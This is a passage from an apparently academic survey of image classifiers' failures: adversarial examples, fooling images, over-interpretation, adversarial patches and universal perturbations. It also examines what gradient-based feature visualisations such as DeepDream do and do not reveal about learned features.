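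The researchers planted that signal, but Ilyas and colleagues showed with their relabelled images that real photographs also contain signals people miss. Some of these may be small parts of visible things, so "invisible" is sometimes too strong a word.

It is less certain that both failures depend on such signals, because each has cases that a predictive signal in the data doesn't explain. For over-interpretation, the pixel subsets that Carter and colleagues selected may get much of their accuracy from the selecting network's choices, and Chefer and colleagues could find pixels in a photograph that supported almost any label they chose. For adversarial vulnerability, Nakkiran made perturbations that fooled the target network but taught a new network nothing about the true classes.

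The premises also don't establish that the two failures are one. A network could rely on one invisible pattern when it labels scattered pixels and on a different one when an attack changes its answer. A direct test would record which internal features respond to the pixels that suffice for "cat", then check whether an attack towards "cat" activates the same features. Neither Carter's team nor Ilyas's ran such a test. Gorton and Lewis's superposition account suggests another shared cause, since an unfamiliar picture could activate overlapping features much as an attack does, but their experiments were about attacks.

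### Regions that extend in nearly every direction

The oversized decision regions that Nguyen and colleagues proposed could cause both over-interpretation and adversarial vulnerability, even if no particular features are involved. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) tried to measure these regions in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* and used them to explain both failures.

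They collected images to which a network gives one class more than 90% probability. Each image started as random static, and gradient steps raised the class probability until it passed 90%. To find out in how many directions the finished images spread, they computed the participation ratio:

d = (λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

Each λ is the variance of the images along one of D perpendicular directions. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give (4 + 1 + 1)²/(4² + 1² + 1²) = 36/18 = 2, so those images effectively spread over two directions rather than three.

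The images that a standard CIFAR-10 network assigns to each class spread over about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while real photographs of one class spread over about 10. The images that CLIP matched to a string of random letters spread as widely as those it matched to "a photo of a bedroom", and both sets looked like noise.

If a region extends in nearly every direction, some part of it should lie close to any picture. Salvatore and colleagues calculated this distance for a simplified region shaped like an ellipsoid. As the region's dimension rose from very low to the full 3,072, its expected squared distance from a random image fell from about 500 to about 50, compared with 512 between two random images. A "cat" region of this kind would contain a great deal of static and also lie within a small change of every dog picture.

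The theory predicts that networks with smaller regions resist attack better, and this held across 18 CIFAR-10 networks. Even in the most robust ones, the images spread over about 250 directions. One network, which classified 71% of test images correctly under attack, produced recognisable images of horses, dogs and deer, the classes with the lowest dimensions. Another, which classified 43% correctly under attack, had regions with about 1,400 to 3,000 dimensions, and its images were unrecognisable in every class.

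The measurements of dimension and distance are less independent than they look. Static spreads about evenly over all 3,072 directions. If a network needs only a slight change to reach 90% confidence, the finished images are almost the same as the static they started from, so they have a high participation ratio and a short distance from the start. This alone could produce a correlation between dimension and distance, whatever the shape of the region. The 90% threshold is also unusually high for robust networks, which typically give 60% to 70% confidence to photographs they classify correctly, but not for standard networks, which often give 95% or more. Real photographs are a narrow standard for human perception, since people also recognise cats in drawings and noisy pictures.

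These objections don't undermine the simpler finding that networks with better resistance to attack also need larger changes to static before they classify it confidently. The two failures do tend to go together, at least in this group of networks, although the threshold may exaggerate the link.

### Removal, distance and transfer

Carter and colleagues distinguish their finding from adversarial examples because an attack adds information to an image, while they only remove pixels. This difference affects a network less than a person, since removing two units of evidence for "truck" changes the ship logit's lead over the truck logit exactly as much as adding two units for "ship".

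Distance looks like a clearer difference, because an adversarial example is very close to a photograph, while a fooling image need not be near any. A common attack limit on CIFAR-10 allows each pixel value to change by up to 8/255, which moves the image at most 1.74 units in the L2 norm. For comparison, two random images of static are typically 22.6 units apart.

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, linked the two cases by altering photographs heavily while preserving the label the network gave them. Gradient steps raised the network's probability for the correct class, and a constraint kept each image at least a set distance from the original. At a distance of 16 on CIFAR-10, the objects had become coloured noise, but a ResNet-18 still gave the original label with nearly 100% confidence. Five people named 85% of the unaltered pictures correctly and 8% of the most altered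 ones. The 8% figure comes from only 12 judgements, though most of those were "cannot tell".

Borji then tried a detector that measures how far an image's internal features are from those of training photographs, without using the network's confidence. With a threshold that flagged 5% of ordinary photographs, it caught all of the dissolved images and 98% of ordinary adversarial examples. A threshold on softmax confidence caught none of either. So an adversarial example can be close to a photograph in pixels but have internal features far from a photograph's, as an image of noise does. However, dissolved images don't seem to need such unusual features to keep their labels. On a small vision transformer, the detector caught only about half of them. When Borji's search also minimised the detector's score, detection on the ResNet-18 fell from 100% to zero and the images kept their labels.

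The other common reason for treating the failures as separate is that they transfer differently between networks. Adversarial examples often fool other networks, while the sparse subsets that worked on one network mostly failed on others. Carter and colleagues infer that the benchmark contains many different patterns that a network can learn. The missingness bias that Jain and colleagues found may also have contributed to the subsets' poor transfer.

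But transfer varies as much within each failure as between them, so a difference in transfer is weak evidence for a difference in cause. Szegedy and colleagues' attacks transferred far more often when the changes were larger, while Nakkiran's hardly transferred. Some fooling images keep their label on a second network, but most do not. When Borji showed altered images to a second network, it kept the original label for about 97% of them on MNIST, 36% on CIFAR-10 and 10% on ImageNet. The altered MNIST digits were still readable, so the second network was often right.

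### When the picture changes and the answer does not

Borji's dissolved images reverse the usual attack, because people see a different picture while the network's answer stays the same. Jacobsen and colleagues call this excessive invariance. They define x* as an invariance-based adversarial example of x if the network gives both images the same output but people would give them different labels. An ordinary adversarial example shows excessive sensitivity, since the network's answer changes even though people would label both images the same.

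They demonstrated this with a network that can run backwards. An ordinary classifier discards most of the information in an image before it computes the logits, but theirs converts the image into an equally long list of numbers and loses nothing. On ImageNet, 1,000 of these numbers are the logits, and the rest play no part in the classification. They combined the logits from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as the first. The network was about as accurate as a ResNet18, with an error rate of 29.5% against 30.4%. A gradient search produced nearly the same effect on a ResNet152.

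Suppose a hybrid image takes its logits from a lion photograph and its other numbers from a dog photograph. Compared with the lion photograph, the hybrid shows excessive invariance, because the animal has changed but the network's answer has not. Compared with a dog photograph that the network classifies correctly, it shows excessive sensitivity. Jacobsen and colleagues state formally that, without a limit on distance, the two terms describe the same wrong answer from different starting pictures. The hybrid is also over-interpreted, since the network reports a lion that nobody sees. At this level of generality the failures are certainly one, but only in the sense that the network's label differs from the one people would give.

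The difference matters again when distance is limited, because reducing sensitivity can then increase invariance. Suppose every picture is a 3 or an 8, and people judge only by shape, which has the value +0.5 for an 8 and −0.5 for a 3. The amount of ink is +1 or −1, and its sign matches that of the shape in 95% of the pictures. A classifier is right every time if it uses shape and 95% of the time if it uses ink.

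If an attacker can change each feature by up to 0.4, the shape value of an 8 can fall only to +0.1, so the shape classifier is still always right. With a limit of 0.6, the shape value can fall to −0.1, and the shape classifier is always wrong. The ink value can fall only from +1 to +0.4, so the ink classifier keeps its 95% accuracy. Adversarial training with a limit of 0.6 therefore favours the ink classifier. But an image with a shape value of −0.1 looks like a 3 to people, and the ink classifier still labels it "8". It would also label a shapeless blot "8" if the blot had enough ink, so training against adversarial examples has produced over-interpretation.

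*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar model and gives a real example of a feature like the ink. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels helps to predict an 8, even after changes of 0.4 per pixel, although people would be unlikely to define an 8 that way.

The researchers tested the trade-off by altering MNIST digits to try to change how people read them. For each digit, a program found the most similar training digit of another class, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and altered the original to look more like it, within a set limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results. With a limit of 0.4 per pixel, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label for 37% of the automatic examples and 88% of the handmade ones.

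On digits that people had relabelled after changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, an undefended network's answer matched the new label 33% of the time. A network adversarially trained at that limit never gave the new label. In another version, the program changed about 26 pixels by any amount, and the match rate fell from 80% for the undefended network to between 27% and 58% for the five robust ones. Another network had been mathematically proven to keep its correct answer on 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel, but its answers matched people's labels on only 12% of the handmade examples. The proof was valid, but it guaranteed that the network's answer would stay the same even when the change led people to relabel the digit.

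Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST because networks trained on it can withstand changes large enough to turn one digit into another. The usual limits on changes to colour photographs are much smaller, so the experiment doesn't show that a robust ImageNet network already suffers from the trade-off. On MNIST, even networks trained with limits below 0.1 were more vulnerable to the relabelled digits than the undefended network. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data helped, but they remained more vulnerable than the undefended network. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) argues on similar grounds that "adversarial example" covers several different limitations, some perhaps still undiscovered.

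### What each kind of training repairs

If the two failures were one, training that removed either should remove the other. Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, provide a good test because they compared networks trained against either failure with networks trained against both. Their joint method, RATIO, minimises the sum

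average of max L(correct label, x + δ) + λ · average of max L(even spread, u + δ)

L is the training loss, x is a training photograph, u is an unfamiliar image, and λ sets the weight of the unfamiliar images. Each maximum is over changes δ within a limit. The first term is ordinary adversarial training, and the second is close to the training that Hein and colleagues had used to lower confidence around noise.

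The table gives results for CIFAR-10. Attacks on the test photographs had an L2 limit of 0.5. The last column shows how well confidence separates test photographs from unfamiliar images altered to raise the network's confidence. A score of 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Mean confidence on unfamiliar images | Separation from altered unfamiliar images |
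|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 0.0% | 62.0% | 1.6 |
| Low confidence on unfamiliar images | 96.4% | 0.0% | 31.9% | 8.7 |
| Low confidence on attacked unfamiliar images | 94.1% | 52.3% | 39.1% | 81.9 |
| Adversarial training on photographs | 94.0% | 65.0% | 55.2% | 42.0 |
| Joint training (RATIO) | 93.5% | 70.5% | 33.9% | 84.3 |

Some training results count against over-interpretation and adversarial vulnerability being a single failure. Adversarial training on photographs hardly reduced confidence on unfamiliar images. For networks trained on house numbers, it lowered confidence from 61.5% to 49.1% when the attack limit used in training was smaller, but raised it to 67.1% when the limit was larger. Training a network to be unsure about unfamiliar images, without attacking those images, gave it no resistance to attacks on photographs.

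The third row of the table is harder to explain if the two failures are separate. This network had never trained on attacked photographs, but it classified 52.3% of them correctly, compared with none for the ordinary network. Augustin and colleagues suggest that it had learned to ignore meaningless patterns in unfamiliar images and then ignored them in photographs too. The effect was weaker on other datasets, with 28.8% correct on house numbers and 6.2% on a reduced version of ImageNet, compared with 0.9% and 0.0% for the ordinary networks. The CIFAR-10 figure of 52.3% comes from a smaller network than the others in the table, because the larger one didn't train properly with this method.

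Joint training performed well against both failures and resisted attacks on CIFAR-10 photographs better than adversarial training alone. When the researchers altered unfamiliar images to raise a class score, the adversarially trained network often became confident before clear features of the class appeared, while the jointly trained network usually became confident only once ears, wheels or antlers were visible. The researchers judged this by looking at examples, not by testing viewers.

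Borji reports a sharper separation. An adversarially trained network that withstood 45% of ordinary attacks still kept its label on every image in his large-distance test, and across several defences the correlation between resistance to ordinary attacks and performance on this test was about zero. But nearly every network kept almost all of its labels, so there was little variation to correlate. The test also measured only whether the label stayed the same, not whether the object disappeared. Since raising a class score in a robust network tends to bring out visible features of the class, some of the images that kept their label may still have shown the object. Carter and colleagues' evidence from a robust network is also limited, because they showed only examples of the sparse subsets it accepted.

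The intervention results are consistent with a shared weakness that adversarial training repairs only near photographs. In an ordinary network, patterns that mean nothing to people can sharply change the scores, both near photographs and far from them. Adversarial training reduces this sensitivity near photographs but leaves most of it unchanged elsewhere, so the two failures could still share a cause even though the training doesn't lower confidence on unfamiliar images. The CIFAR-10 results suggest that the repair can extend beyond the area around photographs, but the ImageNet results suggest that it often doesn't. Even if the two failures share this weakness, they may not involve the same features, because a network could be sensitive to different patterns near photographs and far from them.

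### Patches and universal perturbations

Some attacks don't fit neatly into either category. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) printed a small sticker that makes a classifier report a chosen object. When they put one on a table, the network VGG16 labelled the photograph "toaster" with 99% confidence. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes the patch as visible but unlike any real object. Brown's team optimised it over many photographs, positions and transformations so that it would work in scenes the attacker had never seen.

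A patch can change an image substantially. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022) used patches covering 5% of each image, which is about 7,500 pixel values in a 224 × 224 colour photograph. Changing each of those values by 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale moves the image about 43 units by the L2 norm, while changing every value in the image by one brightness step moves it 1.5 units.

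People still see the original scene, so the patch resembles an adversarial example. They also see that the sticker is not a toaster, so the network has over-interpreted it. The patch can be thought of as a fooling image placed inside a photograph. One could test this by showing the network the sticker on a plain background. If the network still classified it as a toaster, the sticker alone would be enough to produce that label, and the rest of the scene would only have failed to outweigh it.

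A universal perturbation applies the same idea with a fainter pattern. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) found single patterns, almost invisible to people, that cause misclassification when added to most natural images. Patterns made for one network also worked well on others. According to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), patterns whose norm was at most 4% of the image's changed the network's answer for about 80% or more of images.

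These are ordinary adversarial examples in their distance from the original images and in their appearance, but a pattern that works on most photographs can't depend on the details of any one of them. In a linear classifier, adding the same pattern changes the lead of one class over another by the same amount in every picture. If the pattern reduces the lead by 4 logits, the second class overtakes the first in every picture where the lead was smaller than 4. The network treats the pattern as evidence wherever it occurs, as we would expect if the shared-features argument is right. This doesn't show that the pattern is a feature of the data, since it could also be a fault that similar networks share.

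The table compares these cases, with distance measured in pixels.

| Failure | Input | Distance from natural images | What people see | Transfer to other networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling image | Static or a regular pattern found by search | Far | Usually no object, sometimes a resemblance | Partial for regular patterns |
| Sparse pixel subset | Photograph with most pixels masked | Far, though the visible pixels are unchanged | Scattered dots, perhaps a telling colour | Mostly poor |
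| Adversarial example | Photograph with a small change | Very near | The original object | Often, but it depends on the attack |
| Relabelled digit (Tramèr and colleagues) | Digit altered within a set limit | Near by the chosen limit | A different digit | Affects robust networks more than an undefended one |
| Dissolved image (Borji) | Photograph with a large change that keeps the label | Far | Coloured noise | Poor on ImageNet |
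| Adversarial patch | Photograph with a visible sticker | Far, though most of the scene is unchanged | The original scene and an odd sticker | Demonstrated on several classifiers |
| Universal perturbation | Any photograph with one fixed, faint pattern | Near | The original object | Good |

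## How amplification works and what it shows about learned features

Amplification changes an image by gradient ascent so that a chosen part of a network responds to it more strongly. Nguyen and colleagues made some of their fooling images this way, and most of those were unrecognisable. With other settings, the same procedure produces pictures full of birds, dogs and buildings, which researchers study to find out what features a network has learned. But the starting image and the researcher's settings also shape these pictures, so the network may not rely on a feature that appears in them.

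### Climbing towards a unit or a class

A researcher first picks a starting image and a target, such as a single unit or the logit of a class. The network's weights stay fixed. A program computes the gradient of the target f with respect to the pixels x and takes a small step uphill, which *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) writes as

x ← x + η · ∂f(x)/∂x

Here η is the step size. The program then recomputes the gradient for the altered image and updates the image again. Training uses gradients in much the same way, but changes the weights instead of the image.

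*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* credits the idea to Erhan and colleagues, who used it in 2009 to picture the hidden units of networks trained without labels. The 2013 paper applied it to the classes of an ImageNet network. It looked for the image I that maximises

S(I) − λ‖I‖²

where S is the logit of the chosen class and λ sets the strength of a penalty on extreme pixel values. If the logit were a plain weighted sum w · I, the best image would be w/(2λ), the point at which the gradient w − 2λI is zero. The class picture would then be the weights themselves, and λ would affect only its contrast. In a deep network the gradient changes as the image changes, so the result also depends on the starting point and the path.

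The researchers started the search from a blank image and added the average training photograph at the end. The resulting pictures combined several aspects of a class's appearance. They also tried raising the softmax probability instead of the logit, but the results were less distinct, perhaps because part of the rise came from lowering the other classes' scores.

In their 2015 blog post, Mordvintsev and colleagues described adjusting random noise towards an image that the network would classify as a banana. They reported that this doesn't work very well unless it is combined with an image prior, a constraint that keeps the picture statistically similar to natural images, for example by making neighbouring pixels correlate.

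In their best-known class picture, the network's dumbbells had muscular arms attached, and the team suggested that the network might never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it. This would be an ordinary shortcut, like the panda's bamboo. The picture is a good reason to suspect a shortcut, but it doesn't show how much the arm affects the dumbbell score. To find out, someone could crop the arm out of real photographs and measure how far the score falls, then try photographs of arms holding something else.

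### How DeepDream alters a photograph

DeepDream instead takes a photograph and a layer chosen by the user, and strengthens whatever that layer already responds to in the photograph. In the blog's example of the cloud that turns into a bird, each change to the image strengthens the network's response to the bird, and that response guides the next change. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah and Satyanarayan, 2018) draws the same distinction between visualising a neuron, which shows what that neuron detects, and DeepDream, which shows what is "interesting to the network".

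Google published the program two weeks after the blog post as a notebook called *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*. With its default settings, it works as follows:

1. Make four versions of the photograph, each 1.4 times as large as the one before, and begin with the smallest.
2. Shift the image by a random amount of up to 32 pixels in each direction and run it through the network as far as the chosen layer.
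3. Compute the gradient of the target, scale it so that pixel values change by 1.5 out of 255 on average, and add it to the image.
4. Undo the shift and move any out-of-range pixel values back into range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the image has had ten updates.
6. Enlarge the changes made so far, add them to the next larger version of the photograph, and start again from step 2.

Randomly shifting the image (jitter) works against patterns that depend on exact pixel positions, because they lose their effect when the image moves. Starting with a small image lets the program form large shapes first and add finer detail later. Both settings therefore affect how the result looks, whatever the network has learned.

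The choice of layer also affects what appears, with lower layers producing strokes and simple ornaments and higher ones producing complex features or whole objects. In the blog's examples, horizons filled with towers and pagodas, rocks and trees turned into buildings, and birds and insects appeared among leaves. So the photograph influences which objects form, but the training data limit what they can be. The network behind the cloud pictures had been trained mostly on animals, and many of the buildings came from a network trained on pictures of places.

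Miller's article *DeepDream*, adapted from his book on computer art, describes Mordvintsev's first result, from May 2015. Mordvintsev gave the program a picture of a cat, and it produced a beast with dog-like features, two sets of eyes on its head and another on its haunches. Miller finds this unsurprising because the network's training data included 118 breeds of dog and only a few kinds of cat. A couple of spiders also appeared in the background. Because the program can amplify a very weak response, they are poor evidence that the original photograph contained a spider-like shape, although Miller suggests that the machine detected spiders that people had missed.

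### Why a weak response can take over

The notebook describes its target as the overall size of a layer's activations. In the code, it sets the gradient at the layer equal to the activations themselves, which is the gradient of half the sum of their squares:

L = ½(a₁² + a₂² + …)

Consider a layer with two linear detectors, one for birds and one for dogs. Each activation is a weighted sum of the pixels, a₁ = w₁ · x and a₂ = w₂ · x. The gradient of L with respect to the pixels is a₁w₁ + a₂w₂, so each step adds both detectors' patterns to the picture, in proportion to how strongly each detector already responds. If the two patterns are at right angles, adding one does not affect the other detector, and a step of size η gives

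new a₁ = a₁ · (1 + η‖w₁‖²)
new a₂ = a₂ · (1 + η‖w₂‖²)

Each step multiplies a detector's activation by a constant factor, which is larger for detectors with larger weights. Suppose a cloud activates the bird detector at 0.3 and the dog detector at 0.1, their squared weight norms are 1 and 2, and η is 0.1. Each step then multiplies the bird activation by 1.1 and the dog activation by 1.2.

| Steps | Bird activation | Dog activation |
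|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| 13 | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| 20 | 2.02 | 3.83 |
| 30 | 5.23 | 23.74 |

The network's bird response to the original cloud was three times as strong as its dog response, but after 13 steps the dog response is stronger. The picture would show a bird if we stopped at step 5 and a dog if we stopped at step 30. We can't tell from either picture which response was stronger in the original cloud, because the final picture depends on the detectors as well as the photograph.

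The notebook rescales every gradient, so its activations do not grow exponentially. But rescaling changes the step size equally for both detectors, so the dog detector's activation would still grow relative to the bird detector's. Growth stops when pixels reach the limits of their range.

In this example, a detector with an activation of exactly zero would stay at zero. Real detectors overlap, so an activation that starts at zero can still grow. Suppose the dog detector starts at zero but its pattern overlaps with the bird detector's, with w₁ · w₂ = 0.5. The first step adds 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.015 to the dog activation, and later steps amplify it. DeepDream can therefore produce an animal that the network did not respond to at all in the original photograph.

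The photograph's influence can also disappear completely. The notebook enlarges the finished picture by about 5%, feeds it back into the program, and repeats this 100 times. According to the notebook, the original image eventually becomes irrelevant, random noise works equally well as a starting point, and some patterns recur more often than others. By then, the pictures are evidence about the network and the program's settings, but no longer about how the network interpreted the photograph.

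If amplification makes a bird appear in a picture of a cloud, that doesn't show the network would have reported a bird in the original picture. A layer may respond weakly to bird-like features in the cloud while the classifier still correctly labels the picture as sky.

### What the image prior contributes

Current recipes still combine gradient ascent with hand-chosen constraints. *SALVE* (2025) starts from random noise and maximises a feature's activation minus two penalties, one on large pixel values and one on differences between neighbouring pixels (total variation). It also applies random transformations at every step to discourage fine-grained artefacts and encourage meaningful patterns.

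Such constraints can add things to the picture that do nothing to raise the target. For example, *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) makes pictures of features from a network trained on images of neurons, and adds a penalty on bright pixels to promote dark backgrounds. Someone who inferred from the dark background that the feature responds to darkness would be mistaking an effect of the penalty for a property of the network.

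Another popular prior uses the fact that any picture is a sum of waves of different widths and directions. Each wave has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) explains that the MaCo method fixes the magnitudes at their average over a set of natural images and optimises only the phases. According to the paper, MaCo produces more realistic pictures and makes visualisation work on the largest vision models. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MaCo to picture the neurons behind a prediction. However, MaCo cannot properly show a feature that consists mainly of unusually strong fine detail, because it keeps the strength of fine detail fixed.

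*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that hand-designed constraints may introduce outside biases. Some newer methods replace these constraints with a diffusion model, an image generator trained on many pictures, and steer it with text prompts. The paper objects that converting images to prompts loses information, and it proposes an alternative. Another problem is that the generator has learned what cats look like, so if a whisker detector's picture shows a complete cat, the rest of the cat may come from the generator.

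*Fantastic Features and Where to Find Them* (2025) runs the same procedure on a vision transformer with random weights, which helps isolate the trained network's contribution. If a pattern appears only with the trained network, the prior can't have produced it alone, though it may still have changed how the pattern looks.

The other comparison keeps the settings fixed and varies the target. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) took a model that predicts brain responses to images and made pictures for seven brain regions with identical settings. The patterns became larger and more complex from V1, an early visual area, to V4, a later one, which matches what neuroscientists know about these areas. The prior was the same for every region, so it can't explain the differences.

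Even so, the pictures were not typical examples of what the regions respond to. Those made for a face-selective region raised its predicted response to about four times the level for a photograph of a face. Bladon and Bent call them adversarial super-stimuli. An anatomist with only such a picture could guess that the region has something to do with faces but would get the wrong idea of the faces it normally responds to.

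### Whether the pictures help people predict a network

If a picture explains a unit, people who study the picture should be able to predict what the unit will do. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this on GoogLeNet. Participants saw reference images for one feature map, a set of units that apply the same filter across the image, and then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. The references were either amplified pictures or photographs that strongly activated the feature map.

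Participants were right 82% of the time with amplified pictures and 92% of the time with photographs, where guessing would give 50%. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster on average with photographs. Without any reference images, they were close to chance. Experts and lay people did about equally well, and both did better with photographs. The advantage for photographs also held for feature maps that other researchers had selected as especially easy to interpret. With only one reference image instead of several, accuracy fell to 65% for amplified pictures and 73% for photographs.

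The amplified pictures are clearly informative, but ordinary photographs are more informative. Some of the gap may exist because the test images were also photographs, which are easier to match with other photographs than with synthetic textures. Borowski and colleagues defend this choice on the grounds that people need explanations of how networks treat natural images. The test was also easy, since each pair consisted of one photograph with a very high activation and one with a very low activation. People might do much worse on photographs with middling activations, because a picture of an extreme gives little information about them.

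Amplified pictures helped people predict a unit's behaviour in one study, but not substantially more than simpler visualisations did. A larger advantage seemed plausible because ascent should add only what raises the activation, whereas a photograph that activates a unit may contain a dog, a lawn and a fence without showing which of them matters. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, 2021) tested this by asking participants to predict how covering part of an image, such as a dog's head, would change a unit's activation. They were right 68% of the time with amplified pictures and 60% without any.

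Knowing what activates a unit also doesn't tell us how the unit affects the network's answer. Olah and Satyanarayan acknowledge that their earlier pictures of neurons left this out. They therefore combined the pictures with estimates of each neuron's effect on the output, and used these estimates to show, for example, that detecting a floppy ear raised the probability of "Labrador retriever".

### Networks with misleading pictures

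Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that the picture amplification produces for a unit can differ greatly from what the unit responds to in photographs. They altered a trained GoogLeNet so that a unit responded to feathers in photographs, but amplifying it produced a picture of a donut.

Their circuit combines the original feather unit F, a donut unit D and a small added classifier E, which outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for images made by amplification. With k a large constant, the wiring amounts to

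B = ReLU(D − k · E)
C = ReLU(F − k · (1 − E))
A = B + C

Suppose k is 100 and a photograph of a feather gives F = 8 and D = 1. The classifier outputs 1, so B is ReLU(1 − 100) = 0 and C is 8. The deceptive unit A therefore outputs 8, the same as the feather unit. During amplification the classifier outputs 0, so C is 0 and A equals D. The gradient reaches only the donut unit, so the amplified image shows a donut.

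The classifier can easily tell the generated images from photographs because the ascent begins with noise and never produces anything much like a photograph. It was right 99.49% of the time on new images. When the team replaced every unit in the last layer this way and shuffled all the visualizations among the classes, ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With another version, they made the units' visualizations show the Mona Lisa.

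A second trick needs no classifier, because amplified images usually produce much larger activations than any photograph does. Geirhos and colleagues added computations to a layer of a ResNet-50 that output zero until an activation exceeds the highest level seen with natural images. Amplification then produced nearly identical pictures for all 512 units in the layer, while the network's accuracy did not change.

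A company could use such tricks to hide something from an inspector, but ordinary networks aren't built to deceive. The more relevant finding is that amplified images are easy to tell apart from photographs and push units far beyond their normal range, so the researchers checked how an unaltered GoogLeNet processes them. At each layer, they compared the activations for a class's amplified image with those for photographs of that class. They scaled the similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0.

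Through the first two-thirds of the network, the score was roughly 0, meaning that an amplified cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of an airplane or a pizza was. The similarity rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that such pictures do not explain how networks process natural images.

That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the test allows. An amplified cat may have odd colours, repeated eyes and no background, all of which activate units that a photograph would not. This lowers the overall similarity even if the picture also contains the ears and whiskers that the network uses in photographs. The result is still evidence against treating the picture as a typical cat, and each part needs a separate check.

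The paper also proves that finding better maxima can't solve the problem. Someone who knows the images that give a unit its highest and lowest activations, 1 and 0, can guess 0.5 for any new image and never be wrong by more than 0.5. For neural networks in general, no method of using those two images guarantees a smaller error, because two networks can share the same extremes and differ everywhere else. For example, two units might both reach 1 only for the same bizarre image, while one gives 0.9 for every cat and the other gives 0.1.

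The theorem covers the worst case, so it doesn't contradict the 82% accuracy in the study by Borowski and colleagues. Trained networks may usually do better than the worst case, but an amplified picture can't establish that a particular network does. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using such pictures to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always looking at real examples as well.

*Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026) is similarly cautious. It presents class pictures for a network that classifies tissue samples, and warns that the pictures depend on the network, the layer and the optimisation settings. It describes them as conceptual representations, not faithful reconstructions of how the network decides. This criticism does not invalidate the dumbbell example, because the team offered the arm as a hypothesis about the training data, which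 anyone can check with photographs.

### Why robust models give recognisable pictures

Without any image prior, adversarially trained networks often produce recognisable objects, while ordinary networks mostly produce noise. The difference comes from which changes to the image raise the score fastest.

Suppose a hypothetical cat detector uses two patterns. Visible ears add 5 to the cat logit, but drawing them requires a pixel change of length 10 in the L2 norm. A faint pattern adds 3 and requires a change of length 1. The logit therefore rises by 0.5 per unit of change towards the ears and by 3 per unit towards the faint pattern. If the two directions are at right angles, a gradient step of length 1 moves the picture 0.99 units towards the faint pattern and only 0.16 towards the ears, so the logit rises by about 3 but a viewer sees no cat.

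In adversarial training, an attacker can change each training image by up to length 1. This is enough to erase the faint pattern from every cat and add it to every dog, so a detector that relies on the pattern does badly in training. The same change can remove only a tenth of the ears. Training therefore reduces the weight on the faint pattern and keeps the weight on the ears. Ascent on the resulting network then draws ears, because no smaller change raises the cat score as much.

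Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, describe adversarial training as a prior on the features themselves. Unlike a conventional image prior, which restricts only the image, adversarial training changes the network. They found that the internal representations of robust networks are approximately invertible, meaning that one can roughly reconstruct an image from its representation. They could also visualise and manipulate features directly.

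*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a demonstration by Srinivas and Fleuret that one can change the gradients of an ordinary classifier arbitrarily without affecting its accuracy or loss. For example, adding the same function of the image to every logit adds that function's gradient to each logit's gradient, but leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged because softmax depends only on differences between logits. Two networks could therefore give identical answers to every image but have different class pictures. The preference for logits in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* avoids a different problem but does not solve this one.

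Adversarial training restricts this freedom because its attacks follow the gradient of the loss, so changing that gradient also changes the training. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* uses a robust classifier to steer an image generator for this reason, since the resulting changes are expected to look convincing to people. Adversarial training does not restrict a function added equally to all logits, because adding it leaves the probabilities, and therefore the loss, unchanged. A researcher could avoid the effect of such a function by amplifying the difference between two logits, where it cancels.

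The ears in a robust network's picture are good evidence of what that network has learned, but not of what an ordinary network has learned from the same photographs, because adversarial training removes some of the features that ordinary networks use. If an ordinary network relies on faint patterns, as the relabelling experiments of Ilyas and colleagues suggest, then an amplified image that looks like noise may represent what it has learned more accurately than a clear picture of a cat.

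A recognisable picture also doesn't mean that a robust network sorts images as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) used an image generator to search for pictures that one robust ImageNet model confidently assigned to one class and another model confidently assigned to a different class. People labelled these pictures consistently. At least one of the two models had to disagree with people on each picture, but a model with humanlike categories should still have agreed with them on most of its pictures. The individual models mostly agreed with people only at chance level.

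### Recognisable pictures from ordinary CLIP models

Ordinary models can also produce recognisable pictures if the search is different. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) amplified the match between an image and a text description in CLIP, and got pictures of volcanic eruptions, a winter night in Cambridge and recognisable national flags without training any model to generate images. Salvatore and colleagues had only got noise when they raised CLIP's score for "a photo of a bedroom".

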